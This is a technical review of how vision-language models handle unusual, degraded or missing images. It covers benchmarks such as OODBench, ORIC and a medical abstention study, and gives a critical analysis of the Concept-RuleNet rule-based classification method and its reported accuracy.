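Finally, the researchers tested whether OODBench's hard cases were just objects that are hard to see. They used a conventional object detector to find 2,641 difficult COCO objects, and only 206 of these were among the 5,079 hard cases. The two sets also affected models differently. Gemini lost 6 points on the detector's difficult objects and 25 on OODBench's hard COCO questions, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 33 on the first set and 15 on the second. So the hard cases are not just objects that are difficult for a detector.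 But a detector works differently from CLIP, so this test provides little evidence about weaknesses that CLIP and VLMs share.

The checks show that the gap is real and that training text rarely mentions the objects. They do not establish how much of the 27-point average drop comes from choosing objects that similar models had already failed on.

### A test that selects objects by name

One way to avoid the problem is to choose objects without an image model. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a COCO photograph and asked whether a certain smaller object would also be there. If GPT-5 answered no but the object was present, the object could be used in a test question. One such object was a train in an office.

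The researchers compared these questions with ordinary ones from POPE, separating small, medium and large objects. GPT-5 found 94% of the large objects in POPE and 84% of those in ORIC. For small objects, the figures were 78% and 68%. Across all three sizes, GPT-5, InternVL3-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 10 to 19 percentage points lower on ORIC than on POPE. Emu3-Chat, which has no separate vision encoder, scored 22 to 29 points lower.

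Unexpected settings therefore make models miss objects, even when no image model picks the examples. On OODBench's COCO photographs, the share of objects found when the models were asked directly fell by 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for InternVL2.5-8B. These drops may be somewhat larger because image models picked the examples, although the models tested are also older.

Li and colleagues also showed that the choice of questions can strongly affect a score. They kept the photographs from 50 POPE questions but changed the objects asked about. They replaced objects that were present with others in the photograph that suited the scene less well, and absent objects with other absent ones that suited it better. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 100% to 61%. It was 79% on the 2,000 questions that the automatic method produced.

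### Missed objects and invented ones

Every OOD question in OODBench concerns an object that is present. A model can go wrong by answering "no" when asked whether the image contains it, or "yes" when asked whether the image does not. The published precision and recall imply these error rates on the hard questions:

| Model | False "no" to "contain" | False "yes" to "not contain" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 41% |
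| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 59% | 15% |

In both errors, the model's answer implies that an object in the image is absent. The error rates differ greatly between the two phrasings, which suggests that the models also had trouble with negation or favoured one answer, so the rates don't measure only failures to detect objects.

OODBench shows that models miss marginal objects more often, but it cannot show that they invent objects more often. Lin and colleagues note that OOD data can trigger hallucinations but that not all hallucinations come from distribution shift. Yet they count GPT-4o's 35% error rate on the hard questions as hallucination, although in these errors the model missed objects rather than inventing them.

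ORIC measures both missed objects and invented ones, because half of its questions concern absent objects that suit the scene, such as a ball on a baseball field. GPT-5 missed 29% of the present objects and wrongly reported 11% of the absent ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 25% and 15%. Some older models wrongly reported objects more often than they missed them. LLaVA-1.6-13B, for example, missed 18% and wrongly reported 32%. CLIP helped choose the absent objects, so this half of the test has the same selection problem.

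In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an unexpected object and lacking an expected one. GPT-5.2 missed the unexpected object in 19% of the questions about it, Claude Opus 4.6 in 18% and Gemini 3 Flash in 8%. Only 2%, 5% and 9% of their "yes" answers, respectively, were about an absent object. But many of the prompts began with a false hint such as "I am certain there is no object in the image", which pushes a model toward "no", so the results probably overstate how often the models miss objects and understate how often they invent them.

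Cropping the picture to the unexpected object made most models less likely to answer that it was absent. Cropping removes the misleading scene but also enlarges the object, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Either way, a system that inspected regions one at a time might detect some of the missed objects, if it selected the right regions.

A symbolic layer needs different remedies for the two errors. A verifier that deletes unsupported objects can remove an invented ball, but it can't restore a missed train, and a rule that needs the train will still fail. Training can also affect the two errors unequally. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions like ORIC's, the share of absent objects it invented fell from 15% to 10%, while the share of present objects it missed fell only from 25% to 24%.

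## Blurred, noisy and missing images

The pictures in OODBench and ORIC are clear photographs of objects in unexpected places. A blurred, noisy or poorly lit picture may show an ordinary scene, but it provides less evidence about that scene, so the model's answer depends more on its prior. With no evidence, the answer depends only on the prior, and a careful system would decline to answer before reaching that point.

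### From a clean scan to a black screen

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) tested whether medical VLMs stop answering when they should. It used retinal photographs with different grades of diabetic eye disease, photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, and radiology images with yes/no questions. Every question was multiple choice and included an option to abstain, which the prompt told the model to choose if it could not answer with confidence.

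There were 15 severity levels. Level 0 was the clean image, levels 1 to 13 had increasing amounts of either random noise or blur, and level 14 was a plain black picture. The researchers followed only images that a model had answered correctly and confidently at level 0. They measured confidence by the entropy of the option probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy (H) is zero when one option has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. An answer counted as confident if H was below 0.30. If only two options share the probability, the leading one needs about 91% for the answer to count as confident.

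Three models took the test. The table shows how many clean images each answered correctly and confidently.

| Model | Retina | Skin | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 55% | 33% | 59% |
| LLaVA-Med | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Ovis | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med gave the same answer letter for almost every image in a set. Ovis abstained on nearly all the retinal and radiology questions and always chose the first option on the skin questions. The results below therefore cover only MedGemma, a small medical model from Google.

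For each image set and type of damage, the researchers found the first level of damage at which MedGemma was confidently correct no more often than if it had always given the same answer. That strategy would be correct for 25% of retina images, 18.5% of skin images and 50% of radiology images. The researchers then counted how often the model still answered at that level instead of abstaining.

| Images | Damage | Level | Still answered | Wrong | Confidently wrong |
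|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Noise | 4 | 65% | 38% | 17% |
| Retina | Blur | 7 | 16% | 9% | 1% |
| Skin | Noise | 3 | 100% | 64% | 9% |
| Skin | Blur | 5 | 100% | 65% | 17% |
| Radiology | Noise | 8 | 84% | 17% | 6% |
| Radiology | Blur | 7 | 87% | 20% | 9% |

Hao and Floresca call the "still answered" share the mirage rate, but it includes correct answers. On the radiology questions, MedGemma was still right 67% of the time at these levels, so a high rate there doesn't mean it was inventing findings. The clearest failures are the confidently wrong answers, which range from 1% to 17%.

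Confidence became a less reliable sign of correctness as the damage increased. On blurred skin photographs, about 26% of the wrong answers at level 5 were confident, compared with 78.5% across levels 5 to 13 together. A system that accepted only confident answers would therefore have accepted many wrong ones on badly blurred images.

When given only a black screen, MedGemma abstained on all 256 retinal questions and gave all 346 skin questions the same diagnosis, actinic keratosis, which was the first option on the list. It answered 113 of the 128 radiology questions, 81 of them with "no", and got 63% of the 128 right. In the noise test, it answered 37 of the radiology questions correctly at every level, including the black screen, and the right answer to 34 of those was "no". A correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that the model used the scan.

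The retinal result depended on where the abstain option appeared, so it may not reflect good judgement. When Hao and Floresca reversed the list, MedGemma never abstained on a black screen. Under noise, it chose the letter it had favoured before in 99% of its answers. That letter had usually meant abstaining but now meant a healthy eye. Reversing the options also changed its answers to 120 radiology questions with clean images, from 66% "no" to 78% "yes".

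When every word of the radiology questions was replaced by Xs and the scans were left intact, MedGemma still abstained only 3% of the time.

Overconfidence on damaged images is probably common in other medical VLMs. Hao and Floresca cite MedQ-Deg, an earlier test of 40 such models, in which accuracy fell sharply as images got worse while confidence stayed high or rose.

### Questions about images that were never sent

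OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with the images removed. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training behind this drop. OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. Training can evidently greatly reduce this failure, at least on tests that resemble the training tasks.

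Models did much worse on a broader set of questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without any image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, they described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When prompts included the kind of extra instructions evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. OpenAI's test used different questions and scoring, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but its 9% is clearly not a general figure for missing images.

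The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of skin, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. But MedGemma mostly answered "no" to radiology questions about a black screen. The answer a model invents seems to depend heavily on what the question suggests.

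Models can also invent image descriptions while answering correctly. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy when they received no images. Random guessing explains some of this, since it scores 25% on four-option questions, a third of the score of a model with 75% accuracy. But the models must also be inferring many answers from the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on a held-out test.

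They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random choice among five options would score 20%, so this filter probably overcorrects. It removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

Running a question without its image can also help check a system in use. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to identify those that may not depend on it. A match is only a warning sign, because the model's prior may happen to agree with the image. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart images in which a system made this comparison and also varied the questions. The system stopped describing missing images entirely and kept its diagnostic accuracy. This check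 needs no symbolic rules, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Ordinary damage often costs only a few points

VLMs often handle damaged images well. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier studies that VLMs are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain many imperfect images. They tested models on types of noise, blur and snow that affect performance more than most corruptions do. Even so, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy at naming the main object fell only from 94.1% to 87.3%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 90.2% to 87.4%.

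InstructBLIP's accuracy fell only from 70.0% on clean images to 69.5% on damaged ones. A probe trained on the output of its vision encoder named the object correctly in 98% of clean images and 95% of damaged ones. InstructBLIP's robustness is less impressive because the full model was already failing to use much of the information its encoder captured, so losing a little of it made almost no difference.

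Erol (2026) also found a small effect in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*. Mild blur lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model and a much smaller one by about three points each, on 100 questions that both had previously answered correctly.

The effect of blur depends on whether it removes evidence needed for the answer, and blurring only the background can even help. In Chandhok and colleagues' tests, background blur raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on another set of photographs from 67.5% to 74.2%. Selective blurring also helped a little in CounterCount.

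Image damage lowers accuracy more on questions that depend on fine detail. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 VLMs on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 kinds of image damage at five severity levels. The damage made 23% of the right answers wrong and 10% of the wrong answers right, so accuracy fell from 52% to 45%. Of the 19 kinds, blur made right answers wrong most often.

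The corrected answers don't show that the models saw better through the damage, because a model that drops a wrong answer and picks at random from the other three options will be right a third of the time. Sui and colleagues also interpret the corrections as a sign of instability, since the gains on wrong answers and the larger losses on right ones both grew as the damage got worse. They selected questions on which damage changed the answers of three small models, so these rates are higher than they would be on a typical set of questions.

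### Rotation and the relations between objects

Recognising a cup takes less visual information than telling whether it is in front of or behind a plate. *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about such relations when images have fairly mild blur, speckled noise, pixelation or a change in colour strength. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 74% to between 62% and 65% on one benchmark's multiple-choice questions about visible relations, but by only two or three points on the yes/no version. On another benchmark, R-Bench, it scored 80% on clean images and 78% to 81% on damaged ones.

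Turning the picture by 90 degrees had a much larger effect on some tests. The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions from two benchmarks.

| Model | MMRel, upright | MMRel, rotated | R-Bench, upright | R-Bench, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 59% | 80% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 53% | 76% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 30% | 80% | 73% |

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from using the original answer key for the rotated images. If a cup is to the left of a plate, a quarter turn clockwise puts it above the plate in the picture. A model that describes the rotated picture as it appears will be marked wrong. Shin and colleagues argue that people mentally turn the scene upright before answering, so a model should too.

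Rotation removes no visual information and was easy to correct. Telling GPT-5.1 that the picture was rotated hardly helped, but when the researchers used a small separate program to detect the rotation and then corrected it, accuracy returned to within about half a point of its original level. The program identified the orientation correctly more than 99% of the time.

Noise and blur remove information, which makes the image harder to restore. On MMRel, GPT-5.1 lost only three to four points from each kind of damage, and cleaning up the images first recovered at least half of that loss.

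### Invented and missed objects in street scenes

In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) measured both how much models invented objects and how much they missed them in damaged driving photographs from Cityscapes. Accuracy alone doesn't separate these two errors. The photographs were darkened, blurred as if by motion or partly covered with a rectangle, each at three strengths. CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model, chose the most likely objects from a list, while Qwen2-VL wrote descriptions. The table shows what share of the object types named by each model were not in the scene, on average.

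| Damage | CLIP | SigLIP | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 10% | 12% |
| Low light | 17–23% | 12–14% | 10–15% |
| Motion blur | 19–25% | 13–17% | 12–20% |
| Covered area | 9–12% | 6–8% | 7–9% |

Motion blur increased invention in all three models, but stronger blur did not always increase it further. Low light had a smaller and less consistent effect. Covering part of the scene with a black rectangle reduced invention, perhaps because the rectangle hides objects without creating shapes that resemble other things.

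Even in clean images, Qwen2-VL missed at least one type of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians or traffic signs, 72% of the time. The rate rose to 86% with the strongest blur and to between 74% and 84% when a rectangle covered part of the image, but low light did not clearly raise it. Some of the increase from covering is unavoidable, because a model can't report a hidden pedestrian without guessing. CLIP and SigLIP missed something in more than 90% of clean images, but they could select only a limited number of objects, so their rates are a less reliable measure of what they recognised.

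Cheng and Li also asked whether it was safe to drive forward. Qwen2-VL was wrong almost every time by their measure, but they counted unclear replies as errors, and only 4% of its replies to clean images contained a clear yes or no. For a badly damaged image, an unclear reply may be safer than a confident one. A test that scores unclear replies the same as wrong answers can't show whether a model holds back an answer when the image is too poor to judge.

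Strong blur is the kind of damage most clearly linked to both invention and omission in these studies. Covering part of a scene mainly causes omission, and low light has comparatively little effect. Noise has mixed effects: GPT-5.1 lost few points on most relation questions, but by level 3 noise led MedGemma to misdiagnose most of the skin lesions. An absent image causes the most invention, because every visual detail in the reply is unsupported. It is also the easiest to prevent, since ordinary software can check that an image has arrived before the model answers. A blurred image would pass that check, and a verifier using the same image would have the same weak evidence as the model.

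## Rules built from training images: Concept-RuleNet

A sharp image can be as hard for a VLM as a blurred one if images like it were rare in training. Concept-RuleNet, a system by Sinha and colleagues, targets such images, including microscope images of blood cells and satellite images of land. It classifies images by combining a VLM's prediction with written rules, which models generate beforehand from labelled training images. If the rules accurately describe such images, they should correct some of the VLM's mistakes.

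### From labelled images to rules

First, a VLM lists visual concepts in a sample of training images, using each image's label. For example, it is told that a picture shows a basophil, a type of white blood cell, and asked which visual concepts relate to it. Sinha and colleagues used 200 images per class from the medical collections, 50 from the satellite collections and at most 100 from a wildlife collection. The system then merges the lists for each class and removes duplicates.

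A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then writes the symbols. It begins with five things that a picture of the class is likely to show. Next, it receives the list of visual concepts and completes sentences of the form "if [symbol] and [condition], then [class]". Each condition becomes a new symbol, and the symbols together form a rule, with a limit of three symbols per rule. One of the resulting rules is:

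dark-stained basophilic nuclei AND presence of basophilic granules → basophil

Finally, GPT-4o-mini rates each rule by choosing a probability for the class from five options between 0.1 and 0.95, and the system keeps rules that score above 0.7. This filter, called an entailment check, measures only how plausible a rule is according to the model that wrote it. The system already has labelled images, so it could instead count how often the rule holds for basophils and for other cells.

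*Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) describes a system closer to that idea. A VLM proposes rules from a few labelled images, a logic network tests them, and the VLM revises them using the results. On Sudoku grids made of handwritten characters, the system recovered the correct constraints for three sets of characters. Sudoku has exact rules, but an exact rule may not capture the visible differences between blood cells.

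Giving the VLM the label also has a drawback, because a model told that it is looking at a basophil can list the usual features of basophils without using the image. One published list suggests that this happened. For lymphocytes, another type of white blood cell, the medical model LLaVA-Med listed "blue-gray dots" and lymphocytes in the dermis, a layer of the skin, although the images showed individual blood cells.

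GPT-4o-mini still wrote sensible symbols for lymphocytes, such as "Large, dark-stained nucleus". These probably came from what it had learned from text, since the listed concepts were mostly about skin. So rules written after an image-based step don't necessarily get their content from the images.

### Scoring a test image

To classify a new image, a VLM acting as the verifier answers a yes/no question about each symbol. The system uses the strength of the "yes" as the symbol's score. If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words, then

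symbol score = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The remaining steps combine these scores:

rule score = the lowest score among the rule's symbols

class score = the highest score among the class's rules

final score = (1 − λ) × the VLM's own probability for the class + λ × the class score

The weight λ sets how much the rules count. Sinha and colleagues used validation images to choose its value for each collection, either 0.5 or 0.7.

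In the paper's example, the image shows a basophil, but the VLM gives a slightly higher score to eosinophil, a similar cell (0.52 to 0.48). The best basophil rule scores 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the final score for "basophil" is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.715. The VLM's score contributes 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 to the final score for "eosinophil", so the rules correct the mistake if the verifier's scores for the eosinophil symbols keep the best eosinophil rule below 0.91.

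That condition can easily fail, because a verifier that tends to answer yes, as many VLMs do, may give high scores to the rules of both classes. The VLM's original preference then determines the result.

Taking the lowest and highest scores is simple but doesn't give true probabilities. Suppose three independent symbols each have a 90% chance of being present. The chance that all three are present is 0.9³, or 73%, but the rule score is 0.90. Taking the highest rule score also favours classes with many rules. If each rule for a wrong class has a 10% chance of scoring very high by mistake, a class with ten independent rules has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' system runs a task's rules exactly, as a logic circuit.

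### Rules from labels alone

Concept-RuleNet adapts an earlier system, *Symbol-LLM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 wrote rules for human activities from their names alone, without training images. For "board an airplane", it produced 17 symbols, such as "hold a boarding pass", and 12 rules. An older VLM, BLIP-2, scored the symbols, and the system combined the scores with the same minimum and maximum.

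It also scored five wordings of each symbol and discarded symbols whose scores varied too much between wordings, which was about 5% of them. Sinha and colleagues do not describe a safeguard like this for their own system.

The rules improved results on familiar kinds of photograph. Wu and colleagues measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model ranks images that show an activity above those that don't. On one action-recognition test, adding rules raised CLIP's score from 75.7 to 82.2 and BLIP-2's from 91.9 to 92.6.

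CLIP's larger gain may come partly from BLIP-2, the stronger model, which read the symbols. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared two ways of improving CLIP's score on a verb-recognition test. CLIP alone scored 43.9, combining its predictions directly with BLIP-2's gave 44.8, and combining them with the rules gave 49.0. They concluded that the rules added something beyond the effect of a second model. But BLIP-2 alone scored 49.5, more than either combination. The best evidence for the rules is therefore the smaller gain when BLIP-2 used them itself, from 49.5 to 51.4.

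Wu and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining error came from the rules and how much from reading the symbols. People marked which symbols were present in 120 images of ten activities. The table shows the mean average precision with real and ideal components.

| Symbols read by | Rules written by GPT-3.5 | Rules assumed to cover every image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.5 | 83.1 |
| People | 60.8 | 100 |

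Perfect rules would have helped more than perfect reading of the symbols, though the test is small and the right-hand column is hypothetical. One failure came from incomplete rules. A person was climbing up the edge of an aeroplane, and no rule for boarding included that.

Rules written from a label alone can also describe the subject but be useless for classifying the image. For farmland seen from above, the label-only method suggested grazing livestock and farm machinery, while Concept-RuleNet suggested a grid-like pattern of fields and a field of uniform colour. For dense housing, the label-only rules included "high demand for housing", which can't be seen in a photograph. Concept-RuleNet's rules for dense housing were better overall, with symbols such as "Rows of closely spaced houses", but one rule paired "high population density" with "urban environment".

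### Accuracy on five collections

Sinha and colleagues tested three open VLMs on blood cells (BloodMNIST), skin abnormalities (DermaMNIST), two satellite collections (UC-Merced and WHU) and wildlife (iNaturalist). They adapted Symbol-LLM to the same images for comparison. In the main test, each VLM also served as its own verifier.

The three percentages in each cell show the accuracy of the VLM alone, with label-only rules and with Concept-RuleNet. "Chance" means picking a class at random.

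| Images | Chance | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 12.5 | 11.6 / 13.6 / 18.1 | 11.6 / 10.1 / 14.6 | 10.1 / 9.7 / 19.4 |
| Skin | 14.3 | 5.1 / 5.1 / 8.5 | 9.5 / 30.2 / 47.7 | 36.7 / 38.2 / 48.7 |
| UC-Merced | 4.8 | 41.3 / 48.0 / 57.3 | 65.3 / 64.0 / 69.3 | 38.7 / 49.3 / 50.7 |
| WHU | 5.3 | 14.3 / 14.3 / 20.4 | 18.4 / 18.4 / 19.2 | 27.3 / 28.4 / 28.4 |
| Wildlife | 7.7 | 52.1 / 52.7 / 53.2 | 58.1 / 60.2 / 60.2 | 61.3 / 61.3 / 63.5 |

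Concept-RuleNet beat the VLM alone in all 15 comparisons. It beat the label-only rules in 13 and tied in two, with an average gain of 5.1 percentage points. Because the two rule systems score images the same way, the gain over the label-only rules is good evidence that the content of the rules matters.

The gains over label-only rules varied widely across datasets. The three skin results account for about 42% of the total gain. On the wildlife photographs, which the VLMs already classified fairly well, the average gain was less than one point.

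Label-only rules lowered accuracy in three cases: on blood cells with both LLaVA models and on UC-Merced with LLaVA-1.5. The drops were at most 1.5 points, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they show that adding logic does not always improve accuracy. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to Symbol-LLM, because Sinha and colleagues saved time by lowering its entailment threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, the value they used for their own system. Wu and colleagues had found that removing the entailment check lowered Symbol-LLM's score by 2.4 points.

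None of the five collections serves as an in-distribution control. Sinha and colleagues describe them all as challenging or underrepresented, although they say the satellite images resemble some that VLMs see in training. Without the same test on ordinary photographs, the results can't show that the rules help more when images are unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues' gains on everyday activities suggest that rules can help on familiar images too.

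### Small test sets and low scores

Many of the medical scores are near or below chance. On blood cells, the VLMs alone scored 10% to 12%, below the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight classes at random. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 had exactly the same score, as they would if both labeled every image as the same class. Concept-RuleNet's best result was 19.4%, so it still mislabeled about four in five cells.

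The skin scores are harder to interpret because some classes are much more common than others. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, rated the class balance of the skin images at 0.58, where 1 means all classes are equally common. With seven classes and a rating of 0.58, one class could make up as much as about 70% of the images. If the test images had the same mix, always giving the most common diagnosis might beat every skin score in the table.

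The test sets also appear to have been small, judging from the reported percentages. InstructBLIP's 18.09% on blood cells equals 36 out of 199, and its 57.33% on UC-Merced equals 43 out of 75. Most of the other medical scores also fit 199 images, and all nine UC-Merced scores in the table fit 75. If these inferred sizes are right, the UC-Merced test had fewer than four images per class, and the blood-cell test used 199 of the 3,421 images in the official test set.

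On this reading, InstructBLIP's gain of 9.3 points over label-only rules on UC-Merced amounts to seven more images classified correctly. How convincing that is depends on how many answers changed, which the published scores don't show. If Concept-RuleNet corrected seven answers and introduced no errors, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in 64. If it corrected 14 and introduced seven errors, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

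Sinha and colleagues tested significance only for InstructBLIP, across the five collections. They report p = 0.019 for the gain over label-only rules and p = 0.048 for the gain over the VLM alone. Recalculating from the accuracies in their results table gives about 0.03 and 0.06, so the second gain is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level. With only five collections, one unusual result has a large effect on these values. The consistent direction of the results across the three models is more persuasive, but all three were tested on the same images, so the 15 comparisons are not independent.

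### What else could the labelled images do?

The VLM alone classifies images without labelled examples, while Concept-RuleNet learns from up to 200 per class. For the eight types of blood cell, that is up to 1,600 labelled images, plus more for choosing λ. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from having labelled data. Sinha and colleagues present their method as an alternative to fine-tuning, which needs labelled data, but they don't compare it with simpler ways of using the same images, such as showing the VLM a few as examples.

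Ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images do far better on blood cells. In *MedMNIST v2* (2023), Yang, Shi and colleagues trained standard image networks on 11,959 labelled cell images, each shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The networks classified 95.0% to 96.3% of the test cells correctly. A newer network in *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reached 97.3%. The methods Yang and colleagues tested scored 72% to 77% on the skin images.

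These classifiers' higher scores show that even tiny pictures of blood cells contain enough information to tell the types apart, so the low scores of the VLMs and the rules come from failing to use it. The gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using rules, because the classifiers had many more labelled images than Concept-RuleNet and their test sets were probably different.

A method from Doerrich and colleagues would be a useful baseline because, like Concept-RuleNet, it needs labelled images but no fine-tuning. They used DINO, a general-purpose image model, without changing it. They compared each test image with the training images and chose its label by a vote among the 11 most similar. This method averaged 81.9% across 12 medical collections, including the blood and skin ones. It used all the training images, so a fair test would limit it to the same 200 per class as Concept-RuleNet.

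Rules have an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. A doctor can read a symbol such as "large, dark-stained nucleus" and disagree with it, which is harder to do with a vote among similar images. But this only helps if the symbols are informative. Some of the published rules include symbols such as "lymphocyte characteristics are observed", which nearly restates the class name. Asking the verifier about that symbol is close to asking whether the cell is a lymphocyte, so a "yes" explains very little.

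### Does a medical verifier help?

A VLM that verifies symbols for its own prediction may repeat its mistakes, so a separate verifier could help, particularly one trained on medical images. Sinha and colleagues tried LLaVA-Med and concluded that a medical verifier improves performance on both medical collections, but their results mostly contradict this. The table shows Concept-RuleNet's accuracy with each verifier.

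| Images | VLM | VLM verifies its own symbols | LLaVA-Med verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | InstructBLIP | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| Blood | LLaVA-1.5 | 14.6% | 13.6% |
| Blood | LLaVA-1.6 | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| Skin | InstructBLIP | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Skin | LLaVA-1.5 | 47.7% | 34.2% |
| Skin | LLaVA-1.6 | 48.7% | 66.3% |

Replacing the verifier with LLaVA-Med raised accuracy in one of six cases. The conclusion holds only in the weaker sense that rules checked by LLaVA-Med were still more accurate than the VLM without rules.

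The only gain is large, at 17.6 points, or about 35 images if the test set had 199. But it occurs on the skin dataset, where some diagnoses are more common than others, so predicting the most common one more often could raise accuracy without better recognition of symptoms.

When LLaVA-Med did both the prediction and the verification, it scored 12.1% on blood cells and 12.6% on skin, both slightly below chance. Sinha and colleagues take this to mean that the model reasons weakly but can still verify well. A simpler explanation is that it reads medical images poorly in either role, which would fit its results in Hao and Floresca's tests. A verifier that is independent of the main model helps little if it can't recognise the symbols.

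### Which parts of the system matter

To find out where the images help, Sinha and colleagues added the visual concepts to one more stage at a time, using InstructBLIP and UC-Merced. Accuracy was 48.0% without the concepts, as in Symbol-LLM. It rose to 49.5% when the language model had the concepts while choosing its first symbols, to 55.1% when it also had them while extending the rules, and to 57.3% when they were added to the entailment check. Most of the gain came from using the concepts to extend the rules. The two middle figures don't match a whole number of images out of 75, so they may be averages or come from a different test set.

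The balance between the rules and the VLM's own prediction mattered about as much as the visual concepts:

| Weight on the rules (λ) | Label-only rules | Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44.0% | 49.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.0% | 57.3% |
| 0.9 | 38.7% | 48.0% |

InstructBLIP alone scored 41.3%. When the rules had 90% of the weight, accuracy with label-only rules fell below that score. Concept-RuleNet stayed above it but scored 9.3 points lower than at λ = 0.7. The rules work best as a correction to the VLM and are much weaker when they mostly replace it. A user with a new collection would need labelled images to find a good balance between the two.

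Accuracy was 57.3% with concepts from 50 training images per class and 56.3% with concepts from 90. Sinha and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to obscure, irrelevant concepts. Rules with more than three symbols took longer to build and added little accuracy.

### Adding symbols that should be absent

An extension, Concept-RuleNet++, also uses symbols that should be absent from a class. Sinha and colleagues call these counterfactual symbols, though they don't involve edited images. The system picks them at random from the rules of other classes and scores each one by the probability the verifier assigns to "no". For example, a lymphocyte has a round, central nucleus, so the absence of one can be evidence for a basophil.

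With InstructBLIP, accuracy rose on every collection:

| Images | Concept-RuleNet | Concept-RuleNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 18.1% | 21.4% |
| Skin | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| UC-Merced | 57.3% | 58.1% |
| WHU | 20.4% | 21.5% |
| Wildlife | 53.2% | 54.2% |

The largest gain, on skin images, only brought accuracy up to chance. The other gains are small. Sinha and colleagues did not add absent symbols to the label-only rules, so it is unclear whether the extension depends on image-based rules.

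The published formula joins each ordinary symbol to a counterfactual one with "or", so that part of the rule is satisfied if the first is present or the second is absent. If the verifier gives "basophilic granules" a score of 0.2 but gives the absence of a round, central nucleus 0.9, that part scores 0.9. The counterfactual symbol can therefore raise a rule's score but never lower it. The formula would need "and" to rule out lookalikes, so that a lymphocyte's round, central nucleus would count against a basophil.

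Choosing the symbols at random causes another problem because classes can share features. Many types of cell have a dark nucleus, so it would be a mistake to treat its absence as evidence for one of them. A safer method would use labelled images to check that the symbol is rare in the class.

### What "fewer hallucinated symbols" means

Sinha and colleagues say that their system reduces hallucinated symbols in rules by up to 50%. They call a symbol hallucinated if the images in the collection don't show it, such as an allergic response in a picture of a single cell. Such an error enters a rule before the system receives a test image, so it isn't a false statement about that image.

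Grounding the symbols in training images doesn't stop the verifier from reporting things that aren't in a new image. For example, "presence of green areas" is a well-grounded symbol for farmland because many pictures of farmland contain green areas, but the verifier can still report green areas in a picture of a car park that has none. None of the experiments measures how often this happens, so they don't show that Concept-RuleNet makes a VLM hallucinate less about the image it is given.

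Sinha and colleagues measured the symbols in rules indirectly. They had InstructBLIP estimate how likely each symbol was to be present in the training and test images, then averaged the results. Concept-RuleNet's symbols averaged higher than the label-only ones, which averaged less than 0.5 on the two satellite collections. The averages appear in a bar chart, with no count of hallucinated symbols before and after, so the basis for the 50% figure is unclear.

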